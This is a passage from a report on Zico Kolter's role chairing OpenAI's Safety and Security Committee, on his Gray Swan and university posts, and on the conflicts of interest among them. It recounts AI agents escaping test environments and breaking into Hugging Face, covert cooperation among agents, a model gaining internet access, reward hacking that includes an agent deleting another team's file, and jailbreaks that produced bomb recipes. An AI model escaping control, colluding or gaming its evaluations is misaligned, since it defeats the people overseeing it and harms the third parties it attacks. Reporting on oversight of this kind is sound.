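There is good evidence that Kolter's research helped him get the post. Tom Mitchell, who chaired the search, praised him as a researcher, and Carnegie Mellon University described the jailbreak study and the memorization work when it announced the appointment. But the published reasons for choosing him did not include safety, so an equally strong record in another active area of machine learning might have helped him just as much.

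It is harder to tell whether the post has helped the research. The Schmidt award came eight months after he took over, and the university introduced him as head of MLD in its announcement, but his earlier work on jailbreaks would have made him a strong candidate anyway. Before becoming head, he could already recruit MLD students and work with MLD professors. The post may make it easier to get compute or raise money, though no published paper or grant clearly depends on it. The job must also take time away from research, and his steady output suggests only that any gains and losses have roughly cancelled out.

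The claim that the lab's agenda has become the department's has the weakest support. A few MLD professors work with Kolter on safety, but they did similar work with him before he became head. Better evidence would be professors with no earlier connection to him taking up jailbreaks or safety pretraining, or new hires in those areas, but neither appears in the public record so far.

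## Outside posts at OpenAI and Gray Swan

Kolter joined OpenAI's board on 8 August 2024, less than eight weeks after he became head of MLD. He already had posts at Gray Swan and Bosch, and he has since joined the board of the chip designer Qualcomm. The OpenAI post carries the most responsibility because he chairs the committee that oversees the safety of the company's models.

### The Safety and Security Committee

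OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to make recommendations. OpenAI's *OpenAI board forms safety and security committee* (2024) lists Sam Altman, the chief executive, among the directors leading it. Critics objected that most members were OpenAI staff, according to a *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* report that The Bradford Era carried when Kolter joined. Kolter came from outside the company and was the only AI researcher on the board. The year before, he and the team behind Gray Swan had got ChatGPT to produce bomb recipes, and he had told the *Post-Gazette*, "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing."

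In September 2024 OpenAI made the SSC an independent committee of the board, with Kolter as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, Sony's former general counsel. Altman left the committee. It was independent in that no OpenAI executive sat on it, though all four members were OpenAI directors.

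Two OpenAI documents, *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) and the later *Preparedness Framework*, describe roughly this process for a major release:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards for the model.
2. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations.
3. Company leaders brief the SSC on the model's safety evaluations.
4. The SSC oversees the leadership's decisions and, with the full board, can delay the release until OpenAI has dealt with any safety concerns.

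Accounts of the last step differ. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, an Associated Press interview (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", which is a weaker power than ordering them. It would help to know of a case in which OpenAI wanted to release a model and the committee objected, but Kolter would not say whether the SSC had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. In 2024 the committee reviewed the safety tests for the o1 model, but OpenAI did not report that the review changed anything.

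### The agreements with California and Delaware

Kolter's role became more formal in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised to make it easier to raise money and make a profit. Its business became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) formally controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for commitments, including a promise that in decisions about safety and security, those concerns would come before financial ones.

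Under the agreements, Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings as an observer and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. O'Brien reported that California's memorandum names only two people, Kolter and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers that the committee already had. Their main effect is probably to make it harder for OpenAI to take those powers away. They may also make it harder for Kolter to step back from OpenAI if the department needs more of his time, because part of a state's oversight of the company now relies on him.

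### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments.

OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, it attributed new safeguards to both the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for models at that level, regardless of release plans.

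OpenAI released Astra about two weeks later. A TechCrunch report, which Ammon News reposted as *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), described the SSC as having the final say on releases. If that is right, the committee allowed Astra's release, but its reasons and any conditions it set are unknown.

A second pause followed from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This pause covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It is unclear whether the SSC requested either pause, approved it or simply heard about it.

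The break-in happened during internal testing, whereas the SSC's best-documented power is over releases. The committee also oversees the company's safety processes more generally, but it can't supervise individual tests. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes rules under which automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Part-time directors could hardly meet that quickly, so the most they can do is check that the rules are good enough and that staff follow them.

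That depends on what the committee hears. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quoted a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned top executives about poor monitoring of tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that models could come out on time. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the company, argued that the board should be liable if it did nothing about this. It is unclear whether the warnings reached Kolter's committee. They could have, because OpenAI had promised the SSC regular contact with its safety and security teams, but the committee's formal briefings come from the company's leaders.

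Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and called these numbers subjective. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable, though he found the other SSC members serious about the problem.

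Kolter's own public comments on risk have had a different emphasis. In the 2025 interview he said the committee was not only concerned with existential threats. His examples included:

- an agent that leaks data after reading malicious text online
- theft of a model's weights
- help with biological weapons or cyberattacks
- harm to users' mental health

Most of these involve attackers, malicious users or vulnerable users. Christiano worries more about a system that pursues its own goals, which is closer to what happened at Hugging Face. His arrival therefore adds expertise the committee may have lacked, even with a safety researcher as chair. Kolter said in 2025 that very few people had expected AI's abilities and risks to grow so fast.

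TechCrunch reported in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents and that OpenAI had not answered a request for his views. He does not appear to have commented since. Christiano has said that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The SSC's confidentiality makes it hard to judge the committee that way.

In October, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired wrote to the SSC and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they had acted within the company's norms and that their dismissal was making colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company, to avoid making models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety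 researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust". Whichever account is right, the SSC relies on staff to notice problems, so it has reason to care whether they feel able to speak. It is unclear how the SSC replied.

### Gray Swan and its tracker

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh start-up, tests the security of AI models and runs public red-teaming competitions. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Zico Kolter Joins OpenAI's Board of Directors* (2024) and Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* called Kolter its chief technical adviser, which made him sound like an outside consultant. Qualcomm (2025) and his own website also call him a co-founder. The co-founder role matters more for conflicts of interest because founders usually own part of their company, though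 Kolter's stake is not public.

On 1 December 2026 the company launched Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models do on 17 safety benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, described an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was still using. The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. It tested 20 models, including these:

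| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A company that Kolter co-founded has published a flattering result about a company he helps to oversee. That alone is not evidence that anyone skewed the result. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, also did well, and the two companies took the first seven places, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

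An OpenAI model also did best in Gray Swan's public competition in November, in which 4,508 people tried to break 26 models. Gray Swan says it tests models anonymously in these competitions, which leaves less room for favouritism. The benchmarks are harder for outsiders to check, because Gray Swan's own researchers write and run them and keep the questions private. Keeping them private is reasonable, since developers could otherwise train on them, but it also prevents other researchers from repeating the tests exactly.

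The tracker's home page does not mention Kolter or his OpenAI post. It links to an independence policy, but it is unclear whether that policy covers his position. A short, prominent note would let readers weigh the overlap.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, requires evaluators to disclose and reduce potential conflicts of interest. Under these conditions, AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the results. The forum wrote the conditions for evaluators working inside AI companies, not for public trackers, but they offer one standard for comparison. Sharing one director with Gray Swan does not mean that OpenAI governs it. A large contract between the two companies would be a more serious problem under this standard, but it is unclear whether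 one exists.

### Qualcomm, BNY and Bosch

Qualcomm appointed Kolter to its board and governance committee on 2 September 2025. The announcement also lists him as an adviser to BNY, a bank. His first term at Qualcomm was to last until the next annual shareholder meeting, according to *Qualcomm appoints Dr. Jeremy Kolter to board of directors and governance committee* (2025), a summary of the company's regulatory filing. It is unclear whether shareholders re-elected him.

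Fintool, an investor data site, reports that Qualcomm disclosed no transactions with Kolter of the kind US rules require companies to report. That rules out one sort of conflict at the time he joined, but others could arise later. If OpenAI bought chips from Qualcomm, for example, Kolter would have a role on the boards of both the customer and the supplier.

His current status at Bosch is less clear. OpenAI described him as Bosch's chief expert in August 2024, and his website still lists him that way. But Qualcomm wrote that he "has served as" chief expert, in the same sentence as his former job at C3.ai. The role may have ended by September 2025, or the wording may just be loose.

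### The university's rules

Carnegie Mellon limits paid outside work to one day a week, or about 50 days a year. If the limit covers all five of Kolter's outside roles and he divided the time equally, each would get about ten days, which would be very little for chairing the SSC in a year like 2026. He could give OpenAI more time and the others less, and some of the posts may be unpaid or fall outside the limit. His hours at each company are not public, nor are any special terms he has agreed with the university.

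Professors must disclose such work to their department head, which is awkward in Kolter's case. He presumably discloses his own to the dean, but some of the work that other MLD professors disclose to him may be for competitors of OpenAI or Gray Swan. There is no sign that he has misused such information. Still, a professor advising Anthropic might prefer to give the details to someone else, and the university could arrange that fairly easily.

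OpenAI gives the Schmidt Sciences programme access to models, which raises a milder question because Kolter's lab may benefit from a company whose safety he oversees. The offer is open to the programme's other projects too, so a personal favour is unlikely. It is unclear whether the university's rule on funding from companies a professor advises applies here, because the money comes from Schmidt Sciences and OpenAI provides only access.

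### Benefits and doubts

The best argument for the OpenAI post is that a board overseeing AI needs people who understand how it fails. Noam Brown, an OpenAI research scientist whom Kolter once mentored, told the *Post-Gazette* that Kolter's technical knowledge should help him understand the systems' vulnerabilities. Brown is hardly neutral, but Kolter's research supports the point. Unlike most potential candidates for the board, Kolter had already shown that he could get past the safeguards on the company's main product.

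Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, had more reason to be sceptical, because OpenAI had sent a subpoena to his home as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. But he told O'Brien in November 2025 that Kolter seemed a good choice and that he was "cautiously optimistic", especially if the committee could hire staff and play a robust role. He thought the commitments to the states could matter a great deal if board members took them seriously, but could also end up as "just the words on paper".

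The events of 2026 haven't settled that question. OpenAI slowed its work twice and appointed a director who openly doubts that the industry is safe enough, which suggests that oversight there is more than nominal. But the break-ins still happened, and little public evidence shows what the committee did before or after them. It is also unclear whether the committee has its own staff. Without one, Kolter and the other members would have to rely heavily on the company's account of its own models, which is close to the arrangement he warned about in 2023.

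The benefits for MLD are mostly indirect. Kolter sees safety evaluations of leading models that few academics can, which could help him judge which research problems the department should pursue. His contacts might also help colleagues get the access to models that he promised in 2024 to seek, though his board seat has not led to any public agreement between OpenAI and the department. Confidentiality limits what he can share. He can teach students how jailbreaks work, but he probably can't tell them what the SSC learned about an unreleased model, even when it bears directly on their research.
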